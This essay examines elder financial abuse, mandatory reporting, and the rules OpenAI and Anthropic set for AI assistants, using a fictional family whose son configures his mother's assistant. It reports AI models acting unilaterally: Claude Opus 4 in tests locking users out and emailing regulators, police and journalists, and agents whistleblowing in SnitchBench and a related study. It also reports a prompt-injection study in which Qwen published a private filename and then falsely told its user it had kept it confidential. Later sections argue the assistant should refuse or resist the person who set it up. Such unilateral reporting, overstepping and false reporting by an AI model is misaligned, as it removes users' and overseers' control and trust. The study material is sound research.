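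The trial measured caregivers' competence, so it can't show whether the training prevented any theft. It may also have missed the caregivers who most needed watching, because those who steal from a parent are unlikely to volunteer for a course on financial abuse. The course would also teach any who did enroll what investigators look for.

### Reporting against the victim's wishes

The right to refuse services doesn't stop other people from making a report. A California bank teller must report suspected exploitation even if the customer asks her not to, and many doctors and social workers have similar duties. The older person can then send the caseworker away, but the agency will already have a file on the family.

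The best argument for reporting against an older person's wishes is that her refusal may not be her own. She may be refusing because her grandson has spent months telling her that the state will put her in a home, or because she is too frightened to accept help in front of him. If undue influence or fear explains the refusal, respecting it serves the grandson's wishes instead of hers. A visit also lets her hear about options she didn't know she had, and she can still refuse help.

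Other people may be at risk too. The grandson may be taking money from her husband, who has dementia, or he may start caring for a great-aunt next. *Examining the ethical challenges in managing elder abuse*, a systematic review, accepts autonomy as a reason to hold back only if the person is competent and her choice endangers nobody else.

The case against acting without an older person's consent is that a capable adult can make her own decisions. The state decides whether a child stays with a parent who harms him because the child can't decide for himself. But a capable woman of 81 can choose whom to live with, and she may lend money to a man who will never repay it. If the law overrides her only because she is old, it denies her a freedom that a 40-year-old in the same position would keep. One worker quoted in *Service providers’ use of harm reduction approaches in working with older adults*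 warned that professionals could "replicate the abuse by forcing what we think is best" on a victim.

Compulsory reporting may also lead victims to keep quiet. *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion*, a review of reporting duties in psychotherapy, found that people disclose less when they know the listener must report. Its evidence comes mainly from young people and therapy clients, so it is only suggestive for older adults. But many older victims already fear what a report would do to their relatives, so they would probably react in much the same way.

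An older person's refusal may come from fear or undue influence, which is a good reason to check whether it is genuine. If a careful check finds neither, those concerns are a poor reason to override the refusal. Risk to other people may still be a reason to override it, because the older person can't consent on their behalf.

### A grandmother who wants her grandson to stay

Suppose the 81-year-old woman has no memory problems. She receives $2,600 a month and spends $2,000 on bills and food. She knows that her grandson takes about $300 a month with her card, but she tells a friend that she would rather have him than the money.

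Her friend shouldn't assume this settles the matter. She may want him to stay without agreeing to the withdrawals, and may put up with them only because she thinks he would leave otherwise. The friend should talk to her while he is out and ask what would happen if she told him to stop. An answer like "He'd sulk for a day" suggests she is free to choose, while "He'd leave me here on my own" suggests pressure, even if he has never said so aloud. The friend should also check that she knows the real amount and that all the money is hers.

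If her answers are reassuring, the friend should respect her decision. A report would probably achieve little. In many states the agency might not accept it, because she is healthy. If a caseworker did come, she could refuse all help. Her grandson might also find out and leave, and she might never confide in the friend again.

The friend can still help her limit the losses. She could keep her savings in an account he can't reach, pay her bills automatically, and give him a card for an account that holds only what she is willing to lose. Liu and colleagues describe a similar compromise in adult protective services. When a capable client wants to keep an abuser in her life, caseworkers may put safeguards around the abuser, even though some abuse may continue.

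The friend should ask her again every few months, and sooner if her memory gets worse or her grandson takes more. If he starts taking $900 a month, she will be $300 short for food and bills. She would still have the right to decide, but someone who goes without heating to keep her grandson is more likely to be acting under pressure. If she turns out to be afraid of him, or if he is also taking her husband's money, the friend should make the report.

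A social worker with a legal duty to report can't make this judgement, but she can explain the duty before the conversation turns to the grandson, so the grandmother can decide how much to tell her.

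## What AI developers permit, and what AI agents have done

A social worker who learns that a grandson is taking his grandmother's money may have a duty to report him. But OpenAI and Anthropic tell their AI models that they should not contact the authorities on their own initiative. A model may refuse to help the grandson and may talk to the grandmother about the money.

These rules also apply outside the two companies' own chatbots. A firm that sells an assistant for older people can build it on another company's model, which is then supposed to follow its maker's rules as well as the firm's. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it revises every few months. The version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) is still a good guide to the basic structure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the newest version, of 29 October 2026, with its predecessor and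 found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

### OpenAI's chain of command

Every instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. Root rules rank highest, and OpenAI sets them for every conversation and nobody else can change them. System rules rank second, and OpenAI can vary them by product or by the user's age. The application developer's instructions come next, then the user's, and finally guidelines on matters such as tone, which context can override even without an explicit instruction.

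Suppose a company tells its assistant to discuss only health and daily routines, and an older woman asks it how to cancel her son's power of attorney. The company is the developer and she is the user, so the assistant should tell her it can't help with that. The Model Spec gives a harmless example of the same kind, in which a recipe app's assistant declines to give the sports news.

OpenAI allows developers this much control partly because it expects applications that restrict their users too heavily to lose customers. That expectation is reasonable for a recipe app, whose users can download another one. It does little to protect a woman whose son chose the assistant and pays for it, because he may want it to restrict her.

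Root rules limit what the company or the son can have the model do. They forbid the model to help anyone break the law, so it must not follow an instruction to help forge the mother's signature. OpenAI also commits to not letting its models be used for targeted manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. That seems to cover telling a forgetful woman every morning that she promised Anna the house.

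OpenAI wants people to have easy access to trustworthy information that is critical to their safety, but it commits to this only in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages other developers to do the same but doesn't require it. OpenAI argues that users can always turn to its own products, but that is little use to someone whose only assistant is a box on her television.

### How a relative appears to the model

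None of the levels of authority is meant for a relative who manages someone else's assistant. Suppose a son writes "Don't discuss her bank account with her", and his mother later asks the assistant where her money has gone. The son's authority depends on whether his instruction appears to the model as a developer's instruction, a user's message, or a few lines in a profile.

| How his instruction reaches the model | Its authority | What should happen when she asks |
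|---|---|---|
| As part of the developer's instructions | Higher than hers | The model follows it, unless a root or system rule forbids that |
| Typed into her account, as if by the user | The same as hers | Her request prevails because it came later |
| As quoted text or data in a profile | None, unless a higher instruction grants it | The model may take it as information but need not obey it |

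The son will seldom be the developer, though if he can program, he might build an assistant for his mother on OpenAI's models. More often he fills in a form, and the company that runs the assistant decides how to pass his words on. If it copies them into its own instructions, they gain the company's authority. He may not know this, and his mother won't, since users generally can't see what a developer has written. OpenAI acknowledges this, and that a developer's goals may not match a user's.

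When two people share an account, the later instruction at the same level replaces the earlier one. That helps the mother if she speaks last, but her son Mark can repeat his instruction later. He can also pretend to be her, since "I've decided to lend Mark $5,000" looks the same whoever typed it. OpenAI concedes that in applications built on its models, the model can't even detect whether there is a user separate from the developer.

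The third row is less secure than it seems. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 version clarified that a model may sometimes treat a tool's output as having implicit authority if this fits what the user wants. A profile the assistant looks up with a tool might therefore influence it more than a quoted letter would. Even without any authority, the statement "she imagines thefts" may make the model less inclined to believe her.

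Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October 2026 version adds a subsection on how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. According to Mowshowitz, the subsection instructs the model to use what it knows about the user without overgeneralising or revealing private information. This matters when people share an account. If the mother mentions missing money and her son later opens the same account, a model that refers to her complaint betrays her confidence. To avoid that, it would have to notice that the user had changed.

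### Pushing back

OpenAI compares the model to a conscientious employee who doesn't say yes to everything. The model may politely object to a request that conflicts with established principles or the user's best interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. The word "may" makes objecting optional, so a model that carries out a legal but unwise request without comment hasn't clearly broken the rule.

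It is also not always clear whose interests count, since the Model Spec sometimes uses "user" as shorthand for "user or developer". If a son gives the instructions and his mother bears the consequences, the model can object to him on her behalf, but it might then be supposed to respect his decision.

The rule works better when the mother is giving the instructions herself. Suppose she asks the assistant to draft a letter giving her house to her daughter. Under a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the October 2026 version, the model should consider how someone might respond to consequences they have overlooked, and help them reflect. So the assistant could ask where she would live if her daughter sold the house, and suggest that she see a lawyer of her own. It shouldn't treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as her decision. That seems about right for a capable adult, but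 it is harder to apply to someone who agrees to a different plan each day.

OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that the revision is meant to help models use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Two of the five values now central to it would help an older user: supporting people's ability to choose and act for themselves, and care for the circumstances of those affected. The second could apply even to a mother who never speaks to the assistant, such as one whose son manages her money through his own account. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with hard cases. Requests from an honest-sounding son with a forgetful mother are hard in this way.

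### Staying within an agreed scope

A model that can take actions such as paying bills or sending messages must keep to a scope agreed with the user. The scope sets which tasks the model may do, how much it may spend, and when it must stop and ask. It must also include an end time, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new one.

Suppose a mother connects her assistant to her bank account and lets it pay household bills of up to $400 a month. If her son tells it to send him $5,000, the payment is outside what she authorized, and the assistant must get approval before making it. This protects her from a hasty transfer without anyone having to decide whether her son is stealing from her.

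The same rule requires the model to stay within the scope even when stepping outside it would seem to be in the user's best interest, so it can't move the mother's savings to an account her son can't reach. Elsewhere, the Model Spec gives the example of a user who is having difficulties with a colleague or other peer. The model can suggest what the user might say to the peer, but it must never message the peer on its own to sort things out. An assistant that phoned the mother's sister without being asked would be doing much the same thing.

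How well the scope protects the mother depends on who can widen it. OpenAI gives that power to the original user or developer. If the son opened the account in his own name, he is the original user and can approve the $5,000 himself. The end time keeps a permission she gave while she was well from lasting for ever, but by the time it runs out, her son may be the one who renews it.

OpenAI has also loosened a related rule. Under a root rule in 2025, the model was supposed to limit the side effects of its actions, such as sending emails or deleting files, and prefer reversible steps. The October 2026 version makes this a user-level rule, according to Mowshowitz, who regrets the change. A user, or a son typing as the user, can now explicitly switch that caution off. The change may not matter much in practice, since users could already authorise most such actions.

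### The ban on acting as an enforcer

In September 2025, OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives" to its Model Spec. It lists goals that a model must never adopt for itself, including making money for OpenAI and avoiding being shut down. Another is "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", with whistleblowing and vigilantism as the examples. This is a root rule, which means developers and users can't override it. Under it, if a mother tells the assistant that her son has emptied her savings, the assistant must not decide for itself to email adult protective services.

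The ban covers reporting that the model undertakes on its own initiative. It doesn't obviously cover reporting that someone with authority has asked for, because the model would then be following instructions. The mother could ask for the agency's number, or dictate a complaint and have the assistant send it. She could also tell it in advance to message her sister whenever more than $1,000 leaves her account in a day. On this reading, her protection depends largely on whether she thinks to ask and whether her son can cancel the instruction.

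Under the October 2026 version, a model may not evade prohibitions through delegation or indirect action, so asking a second AI agent to contact the agency would also break the rules. Under the October 2025 version, a model should do nothing when two root rules seem to conflict, for instance because silence might help a crime continue.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends the general policy behind this. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal independently. If OpenAI trained them to obey or disobey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone who uses them. OpenAI also notes that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. In a case of suspected theft, those safeguards could include an existing bank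 hold on the account or a recent visit from a caseworker.

There is no sign that OpenAI has since relaxed the ban. OpenAI's release notes for the December 2025 and August 2026 versions don't mention any change, and neither does its note on the October 2026 version, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. But such notes are short and could leave out a change of wording.

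The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but they don't always behave that way. OpenAI says training can lag behind a new version of the Spec or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation. OpenAI adds that a model may do the right thing in training for the wrong reason and then go wrong in an unfamiliar situation. A dispute over money between a confused mother and the son who configured her assistant could easily be one.

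### When OpenAI may call the police

OpenAI does not let its models refer cases to the police, but it may do so itself. According to a comment beside the ban, automated systems look for possible breaches of the company's usage policies. After people have reviewed a case, OpenAI may refer it to the police if it involves "an imminent threat of serious physical harm or other severe public safety risks".

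Theft by a relative does not clearly fall under this. A son who withdraws $300 a week does not threaten anyone's life. His mother may eventually lose her home, but that is neither physical harm nor imminent. "Public safety" also doesn't usually mean one family's savings. A case might qualify if the son threatened to beat his mother unless she signed a document, or if he kept her money and left her without food or insulin.

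OpenAI's monitoring also looks for misuse of the service. A son who asks how to copy his mother's signature may be breaking OpenAI's policies. His mother breaks none by typing that he has robbed her, so her message may never reach a reviewer. If it did, the only outside contact the comment mentions is the police, though a caseworker who could visit her and arrange help would often be more useful. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature doesn't cover financial exploitation, since it is for users at risk of suicide.

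Referral is also optional, and the comment doesn't cover how OpenAI would handle conversations on another company's product. A company that sells an AI companion for older people would need its own reviewers and its own rule about whom they may call.

### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses many of the same questions. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules. On reporting, though, the two companies' positions are nearly the same. Anthropic accepts that an AI might in principle be right to expose severe wrongdoing to outsiders once it has exhausted other options. For now, it wants Claude to rule this out unless someone has authorised it, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for receiving such reports.

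Anthropic's rules against turning an assistant against its user are more explicit than the chain of command in the October 2025 Model Spec. Operators, Anthropic's term for developers, may restrict what Claude does for users but may not direct it to work against users' basic interests. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. If an operator had barred the topic, a mother who asked about her son's power of attorney would at least learn that she had to ask someone else.

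This protects her only if Claude treats her as the user and her son as the operator. As under OpenAI's rules, these roles depend on how people appear in the conversation. If the son types into her account, Claude may mistake him for the user whose interests it should protect.

### The Claude Opus 4 episode

The best-known case of an AI model trying to report someone came before either company published the current version of these rules. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a long report on its tests of the model. In one test, the model worked for a fictional drug company and found what looked like plans to falsify the results of a clinical trial. Its instructions were to act boldly in service of its values and to follow its conscience. It tried to email the US Food and Drug Administration and the health department's inspector general, but no real email reached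 them.

The system card also described Claude locking users out of computer systems and sending evidence in bulk to journalists and the police. Anthropic reported that this could happen when the user had committed egregious wrongdoing and Claude had both access to a command line and an instruction such as "take initiative". Earlier models had sometimes done the same, but Claude Opus 4 did it more readily.

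The reaction was mostly hostile. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, had described the behaviour on the social network X, and many readers concluded that Claude would spy on paying customers. Emad Mostaque, who co-founded the AI company Stability AI, told Anthropic to turn the behaviour off. Bowman deleted the post and explained that the behaviour had appeared only in tests that gave the model unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions. It wasn't a product feature, he said, and didn't happen in normal use.

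Anthropic was concerned that such a report could go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information. An assistant in a family home is likely to be in that position because it often hears only one side of the story. The instructions in the test were odd, but a well-meaning family could write something similar. "Always do what's right for Mum, whatever anyone tells you" is close to telling a model to follow its conscience.

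### Experiments on reporting to outsiders

The software developer Theo Browne turned the episode into a public test called SnitchBench. A model reviews the internal records of an invented healthcare company that is hiding harm to patients in a drug trial. Some runs instruct the model to act boldly for the good of humanity, and others use tamer instructions. The model has either an email tool or a command line, and the test counts how often it contacts the government or the press. Models from several companies did so, so the behavior was not unique to Claude. But every run uses the same flagrant crime, so SnitchBench can't show what a model would do when it's unclear whether there was a crime.

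*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used a wider range of staged misconduct. It counted a case as whistleblowing when the model disclosed its suspicion to someone outside the conversation without the user's request or knowledge. Rates differed widely between model families, and telling the model to act morally raised them substantially. They fell when the assigned task was more complicated, and when the model had more tools and a detailed workflow, which gave it more obvious alternatives to reporting.

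A company that makes assistants for older people could therefore change how often its product reports relatives without writing anything about reporting. A warm description of the assistant as a loyal protector might raise the rate, and a long list of daily reminders might lower it. Neither change would make the model better at telling a thief from an honest son, so the company would need to test the finished product as well as the underlying model.

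### Whether an assistant tells its own user

An assistant that may not contact outsiders can still tell the person it serves what it has found. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (Guey, Jahangir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would do so in October 2026. Each model had a small task, such as checking whether a booking was still active or whether an invoice needed review. The page it had to read also contained a message addressed to a different AI. In the harmful versions, the message asked for something the user hadn't allowed, such as approving the invoice and hiding the approval.

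Half the messages were in plain English and half were in ROT13, a simple code that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. In half the sessions, the user's request ended by asking the assistant to mention any messages it found for other AI agents. The table shows how often each model told its user about a harmful message and identified it as meant for another AI, out of 32 sessions in each column.

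| Model | Plain English, not asked | Plain English, asked | Code, not asked | Code, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 16 | 32 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview (Google) | 0 | 32 | 0 | 26 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (Alibaba) | 0 | 31 | 0 | 8 |

One added sentence accounted for most of the difference in how often the models volunteered anything. Without it they rarely did, although Claude did better than the table suggests. Claude mentioned some kind of incoming message in 29 of the 32 plain-English sessions, compared with six for Qwen, one for Gemini and none for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its low score on coded messages is hard to interpret, since 28 of those 32 sessions never finished, mostly because a provider filter blocked them.

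Guey and colleagues verified 11 plain-English cases in which a model understood a harmful request and did its job correctly, but didn't tell the user about the request. In one, Gemini wrote in its private notes that it would not comply with a request to post the user's confidential filename. It then answered the user's original question without mentioning the request.

Taking fuller notes didn't solve this problem. In a smaller comparison, the researchers asked the models to write down who each message was for and what it requested. Among 32 plain-English sessions without the added sentence, the number in which the notes showed that the model had understood the harmful request rose from 3 to 26, but the number in which it told the user about a message for another AI rose only from 3 to 5. So a company can't assume that a model will mention a problem it recognises.

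In the main experiment, the models carried out the harmful requests in only 6 of 512 sessions, twice by reporting a false stock count and four times by publishing the private filename. None of the six came from Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol, and all happened when the user hadn't asked to hear about messages. In one, Qwen posted the filename publicly and then told the user it had kept the filename confidential.

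Asking for reports may also lead to false warnings, which could start a quarrel in a family. In about 128 sessions, the user asked to hear about messages when there were none, but the automatic scoring still picked up 11 apparent mentions of one. Some of these may be scoring errors, because the two AI judges who reviewed most of the flagged sessions never agreed that a message had really been there.

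The study is relevant to older users because a relative might leave similar instructions, such as "If the bank writes about the transfer, don't mention it to her." A developer could give the assistant a standing rule to tell its user about any request to hide her money matters from her. The results suggest that such a rule would work far better than relying on the model to tell her without one. The rule would have to be stored where the relative can't delete it.

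But the comparison has limits. The messages came from strangers, and the models had been told that text in a source had no authority to change the task. A son who set up the assistant does have some authority over it, and a model might follow his instructions where it would ignore a note on a public board. The user was also an ordinary person who gave a clear task and showed no sign of confusion. The models are also becoming outdated. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026 and plans to retire GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary chats in ChatGPT in December, according to Releasebot.

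No published experiment appears to test what an assistant does when a relative exploits the older person it serves. A useful one would put the same model in pairs of households that look alike at first. In both, the mother says that money is missing, and her son has written that she gets confused. The bank statements show payments to an aide in one household and to the son in the other. The researchers would separately count how often the assistant told the mother what it had found, helped her get advice, revealed her concerns to her son, and wrongly accused him.

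## When an assistant should resist or report the person who set it up

Ruth is 84 and has mild dementia. Her son Daniel lives with her and set up her AI assistant, but he has no power of attorney. The assistant talks to Ruth, keeps a log of her calls, and pays household bills from an account she connected with Daniel's help. Daniel controls the settings and receives a summary of each conversation. Ruth's daughter, Susan, lives two hours away. This fictional family lives in Virginia so that the legal questions have fairly definite answers.

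Over a few weeks, Daniel tells the assistant to warn Ruth about unknown callers, avoid discussing her bank balance, pay his $640 car loan every month as "care costs", tell her that Susan hasn't called when she has, and guide her through signing the house over to him. For each instruction, the assistant could comply, ask a question, tell Ruth, refuse, help her reach someone, or report Daniel.

### What to do about each instruction

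The assistant should follow the instruction to warn Ruth about unknown callers. Strangers rob older people by phone, and a warning leaves her free to answer. The assistant should tell her that it gives these warnings, and Daniel shouldn't be able to add Susan's number to the list. A caseworker or a new doctor would also call from an unfamiliar number, so "I don't recognise this number" is a better warning than "This may be a criminal."

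The assistant should ask Daniel why he gave the instruction about the bank balance, and ask Ruth what she would like. Ruth may ask about money ten times a day and get upset each time, or Daniel may be hiding withdrawals. In the meantime, the assistant can stop raising the subject, but it should answer if she asks. If it can't see the balance, it should say so and offer to ring the bank.

The assistant should refuse to pay the car loan as "care costs" and ask Ruth about it while Daniel is out. She may be glad to help. At $30 an hour, $640 a month would buy about five hours of an aide's time a week, and Daniel may do far more than that. He may also use the car to drive her to the clinic. If she understands the payment and wants to make it, the assistant can pay it as "Daniel's car loan", since the false label would mislead anyone who later checked the account.

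Ruth can't answer freely if Daniel will read her answer that evening. The company should therefore leave what the older person says about money or relatives out of every family's summaries, and explain this rule at set-up.

The assistant should also refuse to say that Susan hasn't called. It should tell Ruth about the call and offer to ring back. Susan is alive and wants to talk to her mother, so the lie would deprive Ruth of a conversation she could have. This differs from the comforting lies some families tell people with dementia, for example that a dead husband is at work, because the truth would make them grieve again every day. If the calls upset Ruth, Daniel could ask Susan to ring at a better time.

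Ruth also has a strong claim to know that Daniel asked for the lie, since it affects how far she can trust him. But she might confront him that evening, alone and unsure of the details. The assistant should tell her about the call at once, and a person at the company could tell her about Daniel's instruction when she is alone and help her decide what to do.

The assistant should refuse to guide Ruth through signing over the house, because she could lose her home and might not be able to get it back. It can explain what a deed does, ask her what she wants, and help her reach a lawyer who acts only for her. If she has always meant Daniel to have the house, the lawyer can arrange it and protect her right to keep living there.

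None of the first four instructions would justify a report by itself. Together with the fifth they are much more worrying. An honest son might well give the first two, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation that covers the false label, the lie about Susan and the house.

### What a power of attorney would change

Now suppose Ruth signed a power of attorney before her dementia began, and it lets Daniel manage her money and make gifts. Only the answer about the car loan changes much.

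| Instruction | Without a power of attorney | With one that allows gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Warn her about unknown callers | Comply | Comply |
| Avoid discussing her bank balance | Ask why, but answer if Ruth asks | The same |
| Pay his car loan as "care costs" | Refuse, unless Ruth agrees to pay it under its real name | Check the document, then pay it as a gift and tell Ruth |
| Say that Susan hasn't called | Refuse, and tell Ruth about the call | The same |
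| Guide her through signing over the house | Refuse, and help her reach her own lawyer | The same |

The Code of Virginia's *§ 64.2-1638. Gifts* keeps the model Act's yearly limit on gifts to each recipient, which is $19,000 in 2026. The car loan comes to $7,680 a year, which is below that limit. Daniel must also judge that the gift fits Ruth's known aims or, if he doesn't know them, her best interest. That includes considering her future needs and her history of giving.

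Daniel can be the recipient because he is Ruth's son. The Code of Virginia's *§ 64.2-1622. Authority that requires specific grant; grant of general authority* by default stops holders of a power of attorney from giving themselves the older person's property, but it exempts holders who are her spouse, ancestors or descendants. If the document lets the holder do everything the older person could do, Virginia, unlike the model Act, also allows gifts that continue her own pattern of giving, even if the document never mentions gifts. If Ruth had been paying Daniel's car loans for years, he might be able to keep paying them with her money without a gift clause.

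Before paying, the company should have a person read the document. Section 119 of NCCUSL's model Act lets anyone asked to accept a notarised power of attorney ask the holder to certify the facts under penalty of perjury. The Code of Virginia's *§ 64.2-1618. Liability for refusal to accept acknowledged power of attorney* gives the recipient seven business days to accept the document or request such a certification. It isn't clear that this deadline would bind an AI company as it binds a bank, but the company could ask Daniel for the same certification, which would put a dishonest son at some legal risk.

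A power of attorney also makes it harder for Daniel to justify hiding Ruth's balance from her. The Code of Virginia (in the chapter beginning with *§ 64.2-1600. Definitions*) normally requires him to show her what he has received and spent for her if she asks. He has 30 days to do this, and another 30 if he explains why he needs them. In powers of attorney made since July 2026, a clause removing this duty is valid only if Ruth signed a statement that she understood it.

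Virginia law also helps Susan. There, a child who believes in good faith that a parent is incapacitated can normally ask the holder for up to five years of records. Under the model Act, Susan couldn't ask to see her brother's records. Daniel owed her no such account when he had only a login to the assistant, so helping Ruth reach her daughter may do more good once he has formal authority.

The gift clause doesn't cover the house, which is worth far more than $19,000. Even if the document expressly allowed Daniel to give the house away, he would have to consider Ruth's need for a home. He could also sign the deed himself, so it is puzzling that he wants Ruth to sign it. A careful lawyer might prefer her signature while she still has capacity. But Daniel may also want the transfer to look like her own choice, so she needs her own lawyer.

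### Whether the assistant serves Ruth

The argument for resisting Daniel has three premises: the assistant serves Ruth, control of its settings doesn't give Daniel authority over her interests, and refusing to help cause harm requires less certainty than accusing someone. If all three are true, the assistant should refuse an instruction that is likely enough to harm Ruth, even if it can't show that Daniel is stealing.

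Daniel could object to the first premise by saying that the assistant works for him because he chose it and pays for it. Legal scholars have had a similar argument about technology companies. The law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating firms such as Facebook and Google as "information fiduciaries", which would owe their users duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, as doctors and lawyers do.

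*AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) calls an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones visible, and puts the user's interests first. The paper is mainly concerned with assistants whose actions or recommendations benefit the companies behind them, but it also mentions a system's funders. Daniel pays for Ruth's assistant, and if it pays his car loan from her account, he benefits much as those companies do.

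Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives a better reason for putting Ruth first. He argues that a company takes on fiduciary duties when it undertakes, through design or by contract, to act in someone's interest and that person reasonably relies on it. An assistant built for companionship expresses attentiveness and concern, and invites the user to confide in it. Ruth is the one who confides in it, so the company has made this undertaking to her, whoever pays the bill, just as a mother is still her lawyer's client when her son pays the fees.

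The company could also serve both Daniel and his mother. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, advise designers to identify the people a system serves and assess their best interests before working out the technical details. If there are several people, the designer must balance their interests impartially, without favouritism or self-interest but not necessarily equally. Daniel has a fair claim to know if his mother falls but no similar claim on her savings, so the company should put her first on anything to do with her money, property or contacts.

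The assistant can put Ruth first without treating Daniel as an enemy. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a user accidentally arranges two dinners for the same evening and the assistant resolves the conflict by delaying one guest's plane. They reply that a truly loyal assistant reflects its user's values, including her regard for other people. Ruth presumably loves her son, so the assistant shouldn't lie to him or lock him out of his own accounts on her behalf.

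The main criticism of Balkin's proposal is about companies' financial incentives. *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) warns that the idea could make people complacent about the power of large platforms and lead them to give up on stronger regulation. *Symposium*, their summary of the article, points out that Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders. Its paying customers are advertisers, so it has little economic reason to put users first. A company that sells assistants to people like Daniel has a similar problem, because he can cancel if the assistant sides with his mother.

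The LPE Project's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, among others, defends Balkin's proposal. One possible reply to critics is that investment firms also have shareholders and still owe their clients loyalty. Lange limits his account to extended relationships with AI assistants and offers it as an addition to regulation, which avoids part of the criticism. But Khan and Pozen are right that a duty does little if nobody enforces it. The company could at least tell Daniel at set-up that he is buying a service that works for his mother.

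Khan and Pozen also object that the person a fiduciary serves normally understands and approves the main terms of the relationship, while most Facebook users do not. Ruth may understand even less about her assistant. Benthall and Shekman draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that fiduciary duties are useful because people can't foresee and agree to everything a complex system might do. Their view seems more persuasive for someone with dementia, since trustees look after money for small children, who can't approve any terms.

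An assistant designed with good intentions may still fail the person it serves. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that an AI system could be more loyal than a human adviser because it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) is less optimistic, since AI agents can deceive and manipulate users even if they don't pursue their own interests. Ruth's assistant could also fail her by doing what Daniel says.

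The first premise is therefore sound as an ethical claim, but it isn't settled law. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that conversational AI should meet a fiduciary standard but acknowledges that it currently has no such duty. Lange leaves conflicts between users, like the one between Ruth and Daniel, for later work.

### Whether control gives Daniel authority

The second premise is easy to defend when the instruction concerns property, because Daniel's login gives him no legal right to Ruth's money. Lange's account also supports the premise. When one company develops an AI system and another runs it, he assigns duties to whichever controls the relevant decisions. If the same reasoning applies inside a family, Daniel's control gives him obligations to Ruth, not rights over her.

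The premise is harder to apply to daily care. Somebody has to decide when the assistant should remind Ruth about her tablets, and she may have asked Daniel to handle all that. If she did, he has real authority even without a document. If the assistant required proof for every setting, honest relatives would soon stop using it. As her dementia gets worse, Ruth will be able to make fewer of these decisions herself.

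*A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) proposes that the law presume certain conduct by companies to be disloyal unless they can show otherwise. A company could treat Daniel's instructions the same way. Its assistant would accept his settings for reminders, volume and bedtime. Unless Daniel gave a good reason, such as evidence that Ruth had agreed, it would refuse any setting that hides Ruth's own money from her, cuts her off from a relative, or moves her property to the person who wrote the instruction.

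Secrecy is another reason for suspicion. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a company that deploys an AI agent may violate the legal principle of loyalty if it gives the agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's. A secret instruction from Daniel has the same effect on Ruth, who asks about her money and doesn't know why she gets no answer. Mentioning his settings in the terms of service wouldn't help her, because hardly anybody reads those terms, as Aguirre and colleagues note.

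Daniel's conflict of interest matters even if he means well. Lange gives the example of a trustee who invests the trust's money in a business she profits from. She has breached her duty even if the investment succeeds, because nobody can rely on her judgement when she has a stake in the result. Virginia law is more lenient towards people who hold a power of attorney, who aren't liable merely because they also benefit. Under either standard, it makes sense for someone else to approve any payment to Daniel.

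According to Lange, a fiduciary should eliminate a conflict of interest if possible, otherwise stop it from influencing the decision, and give up the activity if neither works. For the car loan, the assistant can keep the conflict from influencing the decision by asking Ruth in private. If Daniel insists on being in the room whenever she talks about money, the assistant can't ask her privately and shouldn't make the payment.

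### Whether refusing needs less certainty than accusing

A mistaken refusal usually does less harm than a mistaken accusation, so it should need less evidence. Let *p* be the chance that Daniel is exploiting Ruth, *B* the harm that acting would prevent if he is, and *C* the harm it would do if he isn't. On average, acting does more good than harm when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose the house is worth $300,000 and refusing to help with the deed would save it one time in ten, so *B* is $30,000. If Daniel is honest, the refusal costs the family about $500 for a lawyer. The assistant should then refuse if the chance of exploitation is above 1.6%. Suppose a report would also save the house one time in ten, but reporting an honest son does harm worth $20,000, through distress, damage to the family and the risk that he moves out. The assistant should then report only if the chance of exploitation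 is above 40%. Even if a report worked three times as often as a refusal, the threshold would be about 18%.

The figures are invented, and the harm of a false accusation can't be measured exactly. But the gap between 1.6% and 40% is so wide that the conclusion would still hold after fairly large changes to the figures. The gap is also why the assistant can be right to refuse to help with the deed while thinking that Daniel is probably honest.

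Some mistaken refusals could do as much damage as a wrong report, though. For example, Ruth could lose her place in a care home if the assistant refused to pay the bill.

The law sometimes ties refusing to accusing. Under the model Act, a bank can reject a power of attorney on suspicion of abuse only if somebody has reported it, but the bank needs no report to decline an act that it believes the holder has no authority for. Daniel hasn't shown that he has authority to transfer Ruth's house or money, so her assistant can likewise decline to do it without accusing him of theft.

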